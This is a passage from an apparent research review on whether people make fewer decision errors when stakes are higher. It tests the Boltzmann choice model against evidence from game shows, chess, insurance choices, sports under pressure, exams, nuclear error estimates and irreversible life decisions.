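Someone with an $r$ of 5 thinks the gamble is worth only $1.03, yet the model predicts that they will choose it over $5 almost half the time. This happens because the formula brings the values of different amounts of money closer together as $r$ rises, which shrinks the gap in value between $5 and the gamble. The model predicts nearly random choice when that gap is small, even if the person would give up almost $4 to avoid the gamble.

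Apesteguia and Ballester (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2018) prove that this happens for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, if the model uses either of the two most common formulas for value and the same kind of noise for every option. In the example, the predicted chance of gambling starts to rise again at an $r$ of 0.75. As the payoffs grow, this turning point falls towards 0.19, the level at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure amount. The model then can't be used to identify very cautious people, because beyond the turning point it predicts fewer safe choices as caution increases.

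Apesteguia and Ballester propose putting the noise in the person's taste for risk instead of in the value of each option. In this random parameter model, someone might have a risk aversion $r$ of 0.6 in one decision and 0.9 in the next, and always picks the option that is best for them at that moment. The chance of gambling then falls steadily as average risk aversion rises. When they reanalysed choices by 253 people, they estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with their own. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

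Unlike the earlier model, the new one predicts the same choices at any scale, because with the value formula used here, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change how a person ranks the options. It also implies that nobody ever picks a dominated option, since no taste for risk would favour one. Some people do, such as the university applicants who passed up free tuition, so researchers who use the model often add a small constant error rate.

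Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that the flaw can appear after a modest increase in payoffs, even when the model allows people to differ in how much they err. In their example, Anne has an $r$ of 0.8 and Bob has an $r$ of 0.3, and the variance of Bob's noise is twice that of Anne's. Offered $8 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the amounts triple, Anne takes it 62% of the time and Bob 65%, so Bob now seems more cautious. Tripling the amounts widens the gap in value between the two options by 25% for Anne but by 116% for Bob, because the value Anne places on money rises more slowly with the amount.

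They also prove that such reversals still occur when the amount of noise varies smoothly from one decision to another. Wilcox's contextual utility, which divides the gap by the range of payoffs, avoids them only when the options involve no more than three different amounts. Sung and Wincelberg recommend changing the formula for value instead.

In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024), Keffert and Schweizer accept this criticism of the standard models but think it may have gone too far. When both options are risky, a more cautious person won't necessarily pay more to avoid extra risk, even if they make no errors. So it may be too strict to require that more cautious people always choose the safer option more often. But this defence doesn't apply to the example of the sure $5, because a more cautious person always values a gamble less relative to a certain amount.

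### Game-show contestants

Television game shows offer far larger prizes than researchers can usually afford. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of a show that requires almost no skill. Each contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases containing different amounts of money. She knows the 26 amounts but not which one is in hers. In each round, she opens some of the others and learns which prizes she has not won. A banker then offers to buy her briefcase, and she accepts or plays on. The average prize was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €100,000 in the United States and €25,000 in Germany.

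Post and colleagues assumed that contestants compare the current offer with the offers they might get in the next round. If $V_{\text{play}}$ is the value of playing on and $V_{\text{stop}}$ the value of the current offer, the chance of playing on is

$$P(\text{play on}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{V_{\text{play}} - V_{\text{stop}}}{\sigma\,\delta}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is a constant and δ is the standard deviation of the values of the possible next offers. Noise therefore grows in proportion to the spread of what might happen.

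Suppose a contestant who doesn't mind risk has an offer of €50,000, and her next offer is equally likely to be €30,000 or €80,000. Playing on is worth €5,000 more than stopping, and δ is €25,000. If every amount were ten times smaller, the gap would be €500 and δ would be €2,500, so the model would predict the same error rate. If the noise were constant instead, she would be more likely to make the right choice with the larger amounts.

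Post and colleagues also tried a model with constant noise. It fitted worse in all three countries, and the estimated noise was much higher in the Netherlands, where the prizes were largest, as one would expect if contestants' errors grow with the amounts they are judging. But Dutch contestants also tended to stop earlier, with more briefcases unopened, so their decisions were more complicated. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of large stakes from the effect of difficulty.

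The researchers also had to change their account of people's tastes, because contestants' willingness to take risks depended on their earlier luck. Late in his game, a contestant called Frank eliminated the last large prize, €500,000, and his average remaining prize fell from about €102,000 to €2,500. In the final round he turned down a certain €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, which was worth €995 less on average. A model could treat this choice as an error, but other unlucky contestants behaved in the same way. In the Netherlands, contestants accepted 14% of offers after bad luck, 25% after good luck and 31% otherwise.

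Expected utility theory, fitted with the same kind of noise, correctly predicted 76% of Dutch decisions. Prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, correctly predicted 85%. Post and colleagues let the reference point adjust slowly, so Frank would still have seen €6,000 as a loss compared with what he had hoped to win. If the model described tastes poorly, his decision would count as evidence of high noise.

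Because luck changes the stakes during a game, Post and colleagues also ran the game with students in a classroom, with a host and a live audience. Forty students played for an average prize of about €40, and another forty for about €400. In both groups, students stopped in round 6.9 on average, and the best offer they refused averaged about 82% of the average remaining prize. The tenfold increase seems to have changed neither their caution nor their errors, though groups of forty are too small to rule out a modest effect. This result agrees with the laboratory tests of payoff scale. The television contestants were also less cautious than Holt and Laury's estimates imply. According to Post and colleagues, people with those risk preferences would generally accept the first offer, and no contestant did.

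Other researchers reached different conclusions from other versions of the show. Post and colleagues report that Steffen Andersen and co-authors assumed constant noise in British contestants' choices and found no sign that the contestants minded losses more than gains. Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that Italian contestants hardly minded risk when little money was left in the game but avoided it when a lot was. The conclusions may differ because of the contestants, the rules or the models.

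Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2010), in *Models of stochastic choice and decision theories*, used the British and Italian shows to test how much the choice of model matters. They combined seven theories of people's tastes with five error rules, including a constant error rate. The best-fitting theory depended on the error rule. They found that all seven theories fitted significantly better with noise that varied between decisions and was limited so that nobody could value a gamble above its best prize or below its worst. When the analysis took account of later rounds, a model in which tastes vary from moment to moment also did well. Neither favoured rule is the Boltzmann model with a fixed β.

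### Chess moves with known answers

Chess avoids the problem of unknown tastes because nearly every player wants to win, and computers have solved every position with only a few pieces left. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan checked players' moves against these solutions. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

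They measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Suppose all blunders are equally bad and all other moves equally good. If $b$ is the share of blunders and each good move is $c$ times as likely as each blunder, then

$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{b}{b + c\,(1-b)}$$

In the Boltzmann model, $c$ is $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in value between a good move and a blunder. If $c$ is 15, a player blunders 6% of the time when half the moves are blunders and 38% of the time when nine in ten are, even though a blunder loses the same value in both positions.

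Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. The Boltzmann model can account for some of this, because it predicts more errors when there are more bad options. But their study is weak evidence about stakes, since they didn't compare high-stakes games with low-stakes ones.

In *Complexity and Satisficing* (2022), Yuval Salant and Jörg Spenkuch used hundreds of millions of chess moves to test what kind of error players make. In their model, players' judgments are noisier for complex moves than for simple ones. Players also stop searching when they find a move that seems good enough, instead of comparing every move. This model predicted how complexity affects players' choices better than models in which players always pick the move that looks best, such as the Boltzmann model.

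A player who stops at the first acceptable move can miss a much better one without misjudging it. Making the better move more valuable won't help unless the player searches longer.

### Insurance options that people overlook

Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari and Matthew Thirkettle, in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2021), developed a model of people who overlook some of their options and applied it to households choosing insurance deductibles, the part of a claim that the policyholder pays. Suppose a driver has a 5% chance of an accident each year and pays an extra $60 a year to lower the deductible from $500 to $250. The lower deductible saves $12.50 a year on average, so the driver loses an average of $47.50 a year. A standard random-utility model can explain this choice only by strong risk aversion or an error in judging the options, while their model allows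 that the driver may never have looked at the $500 deductible.

In Barseghyan and colleagues' model, households differ in their risk aversion and in which deductibles they consider, but choose correctly among those they consider. The noise comes from which deductibles people notice rather than how they value them, so it is neither constant nor proportional to the stakes. The model fitted the households' choices better than a standard random-utility model, which gives every deductible some chance of being chosen, even one that no level of risk aversion would justify.

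The two explanations imply different effects of higher stakes. If a driver notices the best deductible 70% of the time and always picks it when they do, they make a mistake 30% of the time, whether the mistake costs them $50 or $500 a year. Higher stakes reduce such mistakes only if they lead people to look at more options. An analyst who assumes drivers considered every deductible will wrongly attribute some of these mistakes to a strong fear of small losses.

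## Do trained people fail under pressure in sport, exams and emergencies?

Most drivers choose an insurance deductible only a few times in their lives, whereas a professional footballer has practised penalties for years, and his coach lets him take them because he seldom misses. If practice and selection protect people from choking under pressure, experiments on volunteers playing unfamiliar games are a poor guide to how athletes, exam candidates or nuclear plant operators perform.

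Sports records cover the same task performed thousands of times with a lot at stake. But most of them measure how well athletes carry out an action, whereas the Boltzmann model covers only the choice of what to do. Chess, exams and emergencies also test judgement.

### Measuring how much a moment matters

The statistician Carl Morris proposed a measure of the stakes in tennis in 1977. As Martín, Martínez and Buldú (2026), in *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*, explain, he defined the importance of a point as the difference it makes to a player's chance of winning the match:

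$$I = P(\text{win match}\mid\text{win point}) - P(\text{win match}\mid\text{lose point})$$

Suppose two equal players reach a deciding tiebreak, won by the first to seven points with a lead of two. Winning the opening point rather than losing it raises a player's chance of winning the match by about 23 percentage points. At 6–5 the difference is 50 percentage points, because the leader either wins the match or returns to an even contest. If players care only about winning the match, this difference measures a point's importance, and researchers can compare the stakes at different moments in a match without knowing how much the players value winning.

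### Penalties during play and in shootouts

When a knockout football match ends level, the teams usually settle it with a shootout, in which they take turns at penalties. Vollmer, Schoch and Brandes (2024), in *Penalty shoot-outs are tough, but the alternating order is fair*, compared about 50,000 penalties from eleven seasons of European men's football. Players scored 82% of penalties during play and 75% in shootouts. Shots that missed the goal account for about five points of this drop and saves for two, so better goalkeeping explains little of it.

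Some of the remaining gap arises because a team can choose its best kicker during play but needs several in a shootout. Among players who took both kinds of penalty, the success rate was still four percentage points lower in shootouts, almost entirely because of extra misses. This comparison may still exaggerate the effect of pressure, because reliable kickers take many penalties during play but only a few in shootouts, so they raise the in-play success rate more. The 51 players with at least 30 penalties scored 85% of them, while everyone else scored 79%.

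Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because players scored 82.4% of penalties in the first half of matches and 81.7% in the second. Kickers may also have good reason to aim closer to the post in a shootout, where they cannot score from a rebound. During play they sometimes can, which gives them more reason to keep the shot on target. But if kickers were aiming closer to the post in shootouts, saves should have been rarer, and they were not.

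Players did no worse when a single kick could end the shootout. They scored 75.8% of kicks that could win it, 74.4% of those that could lose it and 74.6% of the others. However, the stakes are high from the start. If two equal teams each score three-quarters of their kicks, the opening kick changes a team's chance of winning by about 28 points. In sudden death, a kick that a team must score to stay in the shootout changes it by 50 points. Vollmer and colleagues think the pressure comes from the shootout as a whole, including the long walk to the penalty spot and the attention on each kicker. Shootouts probably make professionals miss slightly more often, but they don't miss more often when a kick matters more.

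An older analysis found signs that the crowd puts pressure on players, but not that higher stakes do. Dohmen (2005), in *Do Professionals Choke Under Pressure?*, examined all 3,619 penalties in Germany's top league from 1963 to 2004. He counted a miss as choking only if the kick went wide, went over or hit the frame of the goal. Home players missed in these ways about two percentage points more often than visitors. He judged importance by the score, the time left and the stage of the season, and found that, if anything, players missed less often when more was at stake. He warns that the players who volunteer to take penalties may be the ones who cope best with pressure.

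The more recent European data do not show the same home effect. In league matches outside the 2020–21 season, home players missed the goal on 4.9% of penalties and visitors on 5.2%. In that season, when most stadiums were empty, the figures were 5.1% for home players and 4.5% for visitors.

### Whether kicking second makes players choke

Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta (2008), in *Psychological Pressure in Competitive Environments*, used the coin toss that decides the kicking order in a penalty shootout as a natural experiment. Most penalties go in, so the team kicking second usually has to catch up. If falling behind makes players choke, that team should lose more often. The first team won about 60% of the shootouts, and because the order was random, ability and fatigue can't explain the difference.

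This advantage has mostly disappeared in larger samples. Pipke (2025), in *No evidence of first-mover advantage in a large sample of penalty shootouts*, reports that the original sample had 129 shootouts. In a sample that small, luck alone would typically shift the first team's share of wins by four or five percentage points. In his own sample of 7,116 shootouts, the first team won 50.2%, and he ruled out an advantage of more than two points. Kickers also did no worse when their team was behind or when their kick could decide the result. Csató and Petróczy (2025), in *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?*, also found no advantage in 268 shootouts from European club competitions.

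An even split means only that kicking second does no noticeable extra harm; both teams may still choke equally. Pipke suggests that clubs may have trained their players to cope after the 60% figure became well known, but he found no significant difference between older and newer shootouts.

Results from the Dutch cup do suggest that the advantage of kicking first in a shootout has shrunk. Van Ours and van Tuijl (2026), in *Performing under Pressure*, found that the team kicking first won 63% of shootouts up to 2007 and 53% since. Over the whole period, players scored about 20 percentage points less often when a miss would lose the shootout. But most of these kicks come late, after the best takers have had their turn. After allowing for the order of the kicks, the drop was about 10 points, and in the years since 2008 it was 6 points and not statistically significant.

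Even the 10-point figure may be too high. A kick becomes a team's last chance only if the opponents have been scoring, so comparing it with the other kicks in the same shootout may exaggerate the drop. The Dutch data also include only about 300 last-chance kicks, compared with 2,371 in the European data, where the drop was negligible.

### Free throws at the end of close games

A fouled basketball player shoots free throws from a fixed line. Unlike in a penalty kick, nobody is allowed to block the shot, so an opponent's extra effort can't explain a miss. Cao, Price and Stone (2010), in *Performance under Pressure in the NBA*, analysed nearly 500,000 free throws from eight NBA seasons. They compared each player with his own record in the same season, so differences in ability between players don't distort the result.

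Basketball players normally score about three-quarters of their free throws. They were no worse than usual for most of the game, but became less accurate in the last 15 seconds if the score was very close.

| Score before the shot | Team won after a successful shot | Team won after a miss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point behind | 28.7% | 5.5% | 7 to 9 points lower |
| Level | 69.5% | 35.0% | No drop |
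| One point ahead | 71.1% | 67.7% | About 5 points lower on the last shot of a set |

*Free throws in the last 15 seconds, from Cao and colleagues. The winning percentages leave out games that went to a further period.*

Cao and colleagues were surprised that players did not choke when the score was level, since the shot seems to matter most then. But the winning percentages leave out overtime, which makes levelling the score look less valuable than it is. After a miss from a level score, teams were about equally likely to win, lose or go to overtime. If overtime counts as half a win, a miss leaves the team with about a 50% chance of winning, so making the shot raises that chance by perhaps 20 percentage points. The shot from one point behind is probably more valuable, because a team that draws level has a good chance of winning in overtime. This makes the lack of choking at a level score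 less puzzling, but it doesn't explain why players choke when they are ahead.

Tiredness is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the researchers compared shots in close games with shots at the same stage of one-sided games. Reserves often play at the end of one-sided games, but the results were similar when the comparison included only leads of five to ten points.

Weaker shooters choked much more. For every ten percentage points lower a player's usual success rate was, his accuracy fell by an extra five or six percentage points when his team was slightly behind near the end of a game. Skill therefore seems to protect people, although the researchers can't tell whether it does so by making them more confident. The estimates are less certain than the half a million shots suggest, because only about 1,000 were taken in the last 15 seconds with the shooter's team one to four points behind,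 and only 67 of those were in the playoffs.

Teams have a reason to select players who cope well with pressure. Dietl, Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied the same league from 2004 to 2017 in *Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation*. According to Pipke, they found that players who did well in the tense final minutes earned more. If coaches also give these players the ball, the records will understate how badly an average professional would do under pressure. Cao and colleagues found little sign of this when teams were behind, since players who took more high-pressure shots were not significantly better at them.

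Results for whole teams are harder to interpret. *What NBA basketball players can teach us about pressure* (Hastings, 2018) describes research in which teams facing elimination from the playoffs were more likely to lose. But these teams have often already lost several games to the same opponent, so they may simply be weaker.

### Big points in tennis

Tennis records can hide choking because every point one player loses goes to the other. If both players get worse on important points, they still win all of those points between them. A player who wins a higher share of the important points may be playing better than usual or facing an opponent who is playing worse.

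Julio González-Díaz, Olivier Gossner and Brian Rogers found in 2012 that better tennis players do relatively better on the points that matter most. Martín and colleagues report a similar pattern in matches whose winner took fewer points than the loser. In 166 such matches at the four biggest tournaments, the winners took 49.1% of ordinary points, 51.1% of points that could end a set and 61.9% of points that could end the match. The scoring rules partly explain these figures, because the winner of a match must win its last point.

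So they also measured how each player did in other seasons on break points, when the player who isn't serving can win the game. This record helped predict who won a match, even after they allowed for the share of points each player won in it. But players differed only slightly, and Martín and colleagues cite earlier work that found little consistency in players' break-point results from year to year.

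Good players may also save their effort for the points that matter. In *Rules create unequal rewards*, Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita (2026) analysed 226,795 games by 178 players. Points won in a lost game don't count towards the match, so a player who is far behind is better off saving energy for the next game. Two of the women each won 39% of points when their opponent served, but one won 30% of those games and the other 22%. The more successful player won 64% of points when she led three points to two and 29% when she trailed three to nil.

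Yoshizawa and colleagues argue that choking doesn't explain why players do worse when behind, because the most successful players showed the pattern most clearly. But they classed players by matches won, and a player who happened to win points at useful moments would win more matches, whether or not they had planned it. Still, lower effort when little is at stake is a serious alternative to choking as an explanation in tennis. It produces more failures on unimportant points, as expected if people try harder when mistakes matter more.

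### Bad choices under match pressure

Researchers can use chess to test whether pressure affects judgement as well as movement. In matches with an even number of games, both players have the white pieces equally often, but the one who has them first is more likely to take an early lead because white has an advantage. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta reported in 2016 that the player who began with white won about 60% of matches when the colours were assigned by chance. Pipke thinks this is probably because that player is more likely to be ahead during the match. If so, players may think less clearly when they are behind.

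The random draw rules out selection, but not a change in tactics. A player who is behind may take risks to catch up, and will sometimes lose heavily because of them, even if every risk was worth taking. Counting wins can't distinguish these risks from mistakes. The 60% figure for chess also needs testing on more matches, since the same figure for penalty shootouts did not last.

Competitive weightlifters choose a weight before they try to lift it, so researchers can study the choice separately from the lift. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in 2012, according to Pipke, that lifters just behind the leaders took greater risks, and that lifters near the top of the rankings performed below their usual level although they had the most to gain. Failing at a weight one can normally lift is a better sign of choking than attempting a heavier one, which may be a sensible way to catch a leader.

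### Exams that count and exams that don't

Exam questions have right answers, and candidates need judgement to find them. But people often make little effort in a test that doesn't count, so their score is a poor measure of what they can do when calm. Even if they score higher in a real exam, pressure may still be lowering their score.

A 2019 experiment by Uri Gneezy and co-authors shows how much effort can matter. They gave secondary-school students in the United States and Shanghai a 25-question mathematics test. Just before it began, they handed some of the American students $25 and said they would take back a dollar for each wrong or blank answer. Students in Shanghai received a similar offer in their own currency. Nobody had time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

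The American students' scores rose, while scores in Shanghai hardly changed, presumably because students there were already trying. The researchers estimated that the same extra effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 international mathematics rankings. Anyone who took the original rankings as a measure of ability would have underestimated what American students knew.

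In another 2019 study, Analia Schlosser, Zvika Neeman and Yigal Attali compared how the same people performed at high and low stakes. After taking the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school in the United States, candidates could volunteer for an extra section that didn't affect their score. Men's results dropped more than women's there, and white candidates' results dropped more than those of other groups. The researchers attribute part of the difference to lower effort. Everyone took the extra section after the real exam, so tiredness may have lowered all the scores, but it could explain the gaps only if it affected some groups more than others.

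Ghazala Azmat, Caterina Calsamiglia and Nagore Iriberri reported in 2016 that girls at a Spanish school outscored boys by more when a test counted for 5% of the final grade than when it counted for 27%. The girls' lead disappeared in the exams that made up half of the university entrance grade. Girls may have choked as the stakes rose, or boys may have made little effort until the result mattered. We can't tell from the shrinking gap which group changed, because scores also depend on how hard each test is. The GRE comparison makes the second explanation plausible.

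### How engineers estimate errors in emergencies

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake. They start with an error rate for normal conditions and multiply it to account for problems such as poor instructions, lack of time and stress. These methods usually raise the estimated error rate in an emergency, when a mistake could do the most harm, whereas a Boltzmann model with a fixed β lowers it.

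Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out one of the best-known methods for estimating how often people make errors, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They distinguished routine tasks, which operators carry out step by step, from dynamic tasks, in which operators have to monitor several things and decide what to do.

| Stress | Routine task, skilled operator | Dynamic task, skilled operator | Dynamic task, novice |
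|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Best level | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high | × 2 | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | × 5 | 25% error rate | 50% error rate |

*How THERP adjusts the normal error rate for stress.*

Performance follows an inverted U, since boredom also doubles the error rate. Training helps but does not remove the effect of stress. A skilled operator who gets one routine step in 1,000 wrong under normal conditions would get five wrong under extreme stress. For a dynamic task under extreme stress, the method sets even a skilled operator's failure rate at a quarter, regardless of their normal error rate.

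SPAR-H, a simpler method that the same regulator published in 2005, starts with a 1% chance of error in working out what is wrong and a 0.1% chance of error in carrying out an action. It doubles both chances for high stress and multiplies them by five for extreme stress.

To match these figures, β would have to fall sharply in an emergency. In a choice between two options, an error rate of 1% means that β times the gap is about 4.6. If an emergency made the gap ten times wider and β stayed the same, errors would practically disappear. β would have to drop to about a sixteenth of its normal value for the error rate to rise to 5% instead.

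The evidence behind the multipliers is weak. Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement. For extreme stress, they drew on old military research, including reports of mistakes by bomber crews during in-flight emergencies and experiments that made army recruits believe they were in danger. SPAR-H set its multipliers partly by comparing them with those in earlier methods, including THERP, so its agreement with THERP is not independent confirmation. Engineers can observe trained crews in simulators, but the crews know that no one will be hurt. Serious accidents are too rare to provide reliable error rates.

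The multipliers also reflect more than the size of the stakes. In a real emergency, alarms sound simultaneously, instruments may give conflicting readings and operators face a fault they have rarely or never seen. These conditions would make mistakes more common even if nothing depended on the outcome. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers would have to give operators the same fault, workload and time limit, and change only what they stood to lose.

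## Are irreversible decisions made more carefully and more correctly?

A plant operator in an emergency may be unable to undo a mistake, and many other high-stakes decisions are also final. But a decision's stakes don't determine whether it can be reversed. A tattoo costs little and lasts for life, while someone who spends thousands of pounds moving to another city can usually move back. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for any extra care people take over a choice they can't undo, and that care may or may not improve the choice.

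### When waiting is worth the cost

One sensible response to an irreversible decision is to put it off. For example, a baker is deciding whether to turn her shop into a café. Next month the council will announce whether it is closing the street to cars, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The café will earn her an extra £30,000 if the street closes and lose her £20,000 if it doesn't.

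Converting the shop now is worth £5,000 on average. Waiting a month costs her £2,000 in lost trade but lets her convert only if the news is good. Half the time she gains £30,000 and half the time nothing, so waiting is worth £13,000 on average after subtracting the lost trade. An observer who compared only converting with not converting would think she was making a £5,000 mistake by waiting.

The answer changes if she can undo the conversion. If turning the café back into a bakery limits her loss to £1,000, converting now is worth £14,500 on average, and waiting becomes the mistake. In general, if bad news has probability $p$, acting too soon then costs $L$, and waiting costs $c$, waiting is better when

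$$pL > c$$

Irreversibility raises $L$, here from £1,000 to £20,000. The Boltzmann model can account for irreversibility if the analyst includes waiting as a third option and works out its value. But waiting helps only if useful information will arrive in the meantime, and it can be irreversible too, for instance if a rival opens a café first.

### How people choose a way of deciding

Psychologists have studied whether people think harder about irreversible decisions. *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies* (Beach and Mitchell, 1978) proposed that people choose a decision strategy by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. *Accountability of the Decision Maker* (Marcy, 1990) describes the model's three kinds of strategy: following a habit or simple rule, working through the options mentally, and using a formal method that requires training or equipment. More formal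 methods take more effort, but people generally expect them to give better answers.

Suppose a shopper picks the right coat 70% of the time by habit, and 90% of the time if she spends £10 worth of effort comparing coats. The comparison is worthwhile only if a wrong choice costs more than £50. If she can return the coat for £5 postage, habit is good enough. If the sale is final and the wrong coat would waste £80, she should compare. By this reasoning, which is also that of Smith and Walker's account of effort, irreversibility matters only because it makes a mistake more expensive. A reversible decision in which a mistake also costs £80 should get just as much thought.

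Beach and Mitchell expected people to use more analytic strategies when a decision was irreversible or significant, or when they felt accountable for it. Daniel McAllister, Mitchell and Beach tested these ideas in three experiments in 1979. According to Marcy, people chose more analytic strategies for irreversible decisions in the first experiment and actually used them in the second. They also felt more pressure to be right. Decisions that mattered more to a company's profits had similar effects.

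People also rated the irreversible decisions as more important. They may have taken more care because they thought more was at stake, as the cost-benefit account predicts, rather than because of irreversibility itself.

Huffman's *The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior* reports further experiments that supported the model. People's impressions of how much each feature of a decision influenced them roughly matched its measured influence. The evidence on accountability is less consistent. Marcy varied whether people felt accountable to themselves or to others in an exercise about dismissing employees. Neither kind of accountability had a significant overall effect on how they searched for information.

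These experiments measured how people made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. A more analytic strategy isn't always more accurate. In the experiment by Arkes and co-authors on predicting honours students, people paid for accuracy did slightly worse because they abandoned a simple formula that worked.

### People grow to like what they can't change

Satisfaction is another possible measure of a good decision. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to develop photographs and let each of them keep one of their two best prints. They told some students that the choice was final and others that they could swap the prints within the next few days. Over those days, students whose choice was final came to prefer their print more strongly than students who could still swap did. Another group, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the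 chance to swap to make no difference.

Students who knew that their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which people learned only after choosing whether they could change their minds. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. Fifteen minutes later, those with a final choice had moved their chosen poster up the ranking by 0.7 places on average, while those who could exchange it within a month had hardly moved theirs. Only 29 students took part in this comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

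Both groups had chosen under identical conditions, so neither can have chosen better. Gilbert and Ebert think that people make the best of an outcome once they are stuck with it, but keep looking for faults while they can still change it. If so, satisfaction is poor evidence of a good decision, and researchers who judge decisions by it will tend to overrate irreversible ones.

Most people still want the option to change. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their posters. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who buys a car with a refund period can learn a lot from driving it for a few days.

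Gilbert and Ebert's photography experiment doesn't show whether people choose more accurately when a choice is final. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 10 gave up the print they had just said they preferred, but Gilbert and Ebert don't report how many of those 10 had a final choice. That breakdown would have tested the question directly, though with too few students to settle it.

### Very little evidence on error rates

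Hardly any research measures how irreversibility affects error rates. A good test would give everyone the same reward and the same problem with a known right answer, and randomly decide who could revise their answer later. None of the experiments described here did this.

Such a test would also have to distinguish people's first choices from the ones they end up with. Suppose people choose correctly 85% of the time when a choice is final, but only 80% of the time when they can change it, because they take less care. If those who can change their choice later correct half of their mistakes, 90% of them end up with the right option. People would then make final choices more carefully but end up with the right option less often. The university applicants in Victoria corrected some of their most serious mistakes this way after they learned their exam scores.

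But people don't always use the chance to correct a mistake. With the same figures, final choices leave fewer uncorrected mistakes than reversible choices if people correct fewer than a quarter of the mistakes they could reverse. Only one student in the photography experiment swapped prints. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that shops can afford generous return policies because most dissatisfied customers never return anything.

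### Tossing a coin over a major decision

Researchers can't order people to quit their jobs, but some people will let a coin toss settle such a decision. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt reports an experiment in which people struggling with a decision tossed a virtual coin on a website. In most cases, heads meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year from January 2013, and Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

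He separated important decisions, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or having a child, from less important ones, such as going on a diet or dyeing one's hair. For important decisions, people whose coin landed on change were about 11 percentage points more likely to report making the change than people whose coin landed on no change. For less important ones, the difference was 36 points.

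Because the coin landed at random, Levitt could estimate how the change itself affected happiness. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), an earlier version of the research, reports happiness on a scale from 1 to 10. Six months after tossing a coin over an important decision, people who got heads were about a quarter of a point happier than those who got tails. If this difference came entirely from the extra 11 people in every 100 who made a change, those people gained an average of about 2.2 points (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 3.4). At two months the estimated gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant, and for less important decisions there was no sign of a gain at either time.

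Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If they judged these decisions well, those who were nearly undecided should have been equally happy, on average, whether or not they made the change. The Boltzmann model with accurate values predicts errors in both directions when two options are close. A consistent bias towards doing nothing would therefore be a different kind of mistake, which changing β can't represent.

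Some of the caution may be reasonable, however. Someone who stays in a job can still quit next year, but someone who quits often can't return. A sensible person who is torn between the two must therefore expect to be happier after quitting, by enough to make up for losing the option to wait. A survey of happiness at six months doesn't measure the value of that option.

The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited them largely through the podcast and blog of *Freakonomics*, the popular economics book he co-wrote, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were stuck on a decision and willing to toss a coin over it, so they may have been worse than most people at making changes when they needed to.

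Levitt relied on self-reports, and many people never answered the surveys. He used reports from friends and relatives to check for bias. People who had followed the coin were about six percentage points more likely to reply, which he estimates could account for a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. Happy people who got heads were not noticeably more likely to reply than happy people who got tails, which is reassuring. But too few friends replied for him to check the 2.2-point gain against their reports.

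The estimate also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by getting people to change. If being told to change raised everyone's happiness by 0.1 points, perhaps because it felt encouraging, that would add about 0.9 points to the estimated gain.

Levitt also did not compare reversible decisions with irreversible ones. His raters classed moving as important and getting a tattoo as less important, although a tattoo is harder to undo. The estimates for these two decisions are far too imprecise to show whether irreversibility made a difference.

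### A lump sum or a yearly payment

In the early 1990s, people who agreed to leave the US military could choose between a lump sum and a series of yearly payments. Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, studied more than 65,000 of them. Most took the lump sum, even though the yearly payments were worth more to anyone who discounted future money by less than about 17% a year. Their choices saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

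Someone who discounts the future at 17% a year would want about $48,000 in ten years' time to give up $10,000 today. Anyone who could borrow at 8% would do better to take the yearly payments and borrow whatever they needed. By this standard, tens of thousands of people made an expensive mistake in a decision that few would ever face again.

But the lump sum may have been the better choice for many of them. A person leaving the military might need money at once to move house or start a business, and a bank might not lend it to someone without a job. Paying off a credit card that charges 18% is worth more than a 17% return. Others may have doubted that the government would keep paying, or may have cared much more about the present than the future.

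Pleeter and Warner's estimates of people's discount rates range from zero to over 30%, and vary with education, age, number of dependents and scores on ability tests, among other things. The link with test scores might mean some people miscalculated, but people with low scores may also have had smaller savings and more trouble borrowing. An analyst who assumes that everyone discounts the future at 5% will find many mistakes in these choices, far more than one who estimates each person's discount rate from the same choices.

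### Whether large decisions suffer from lack of practice

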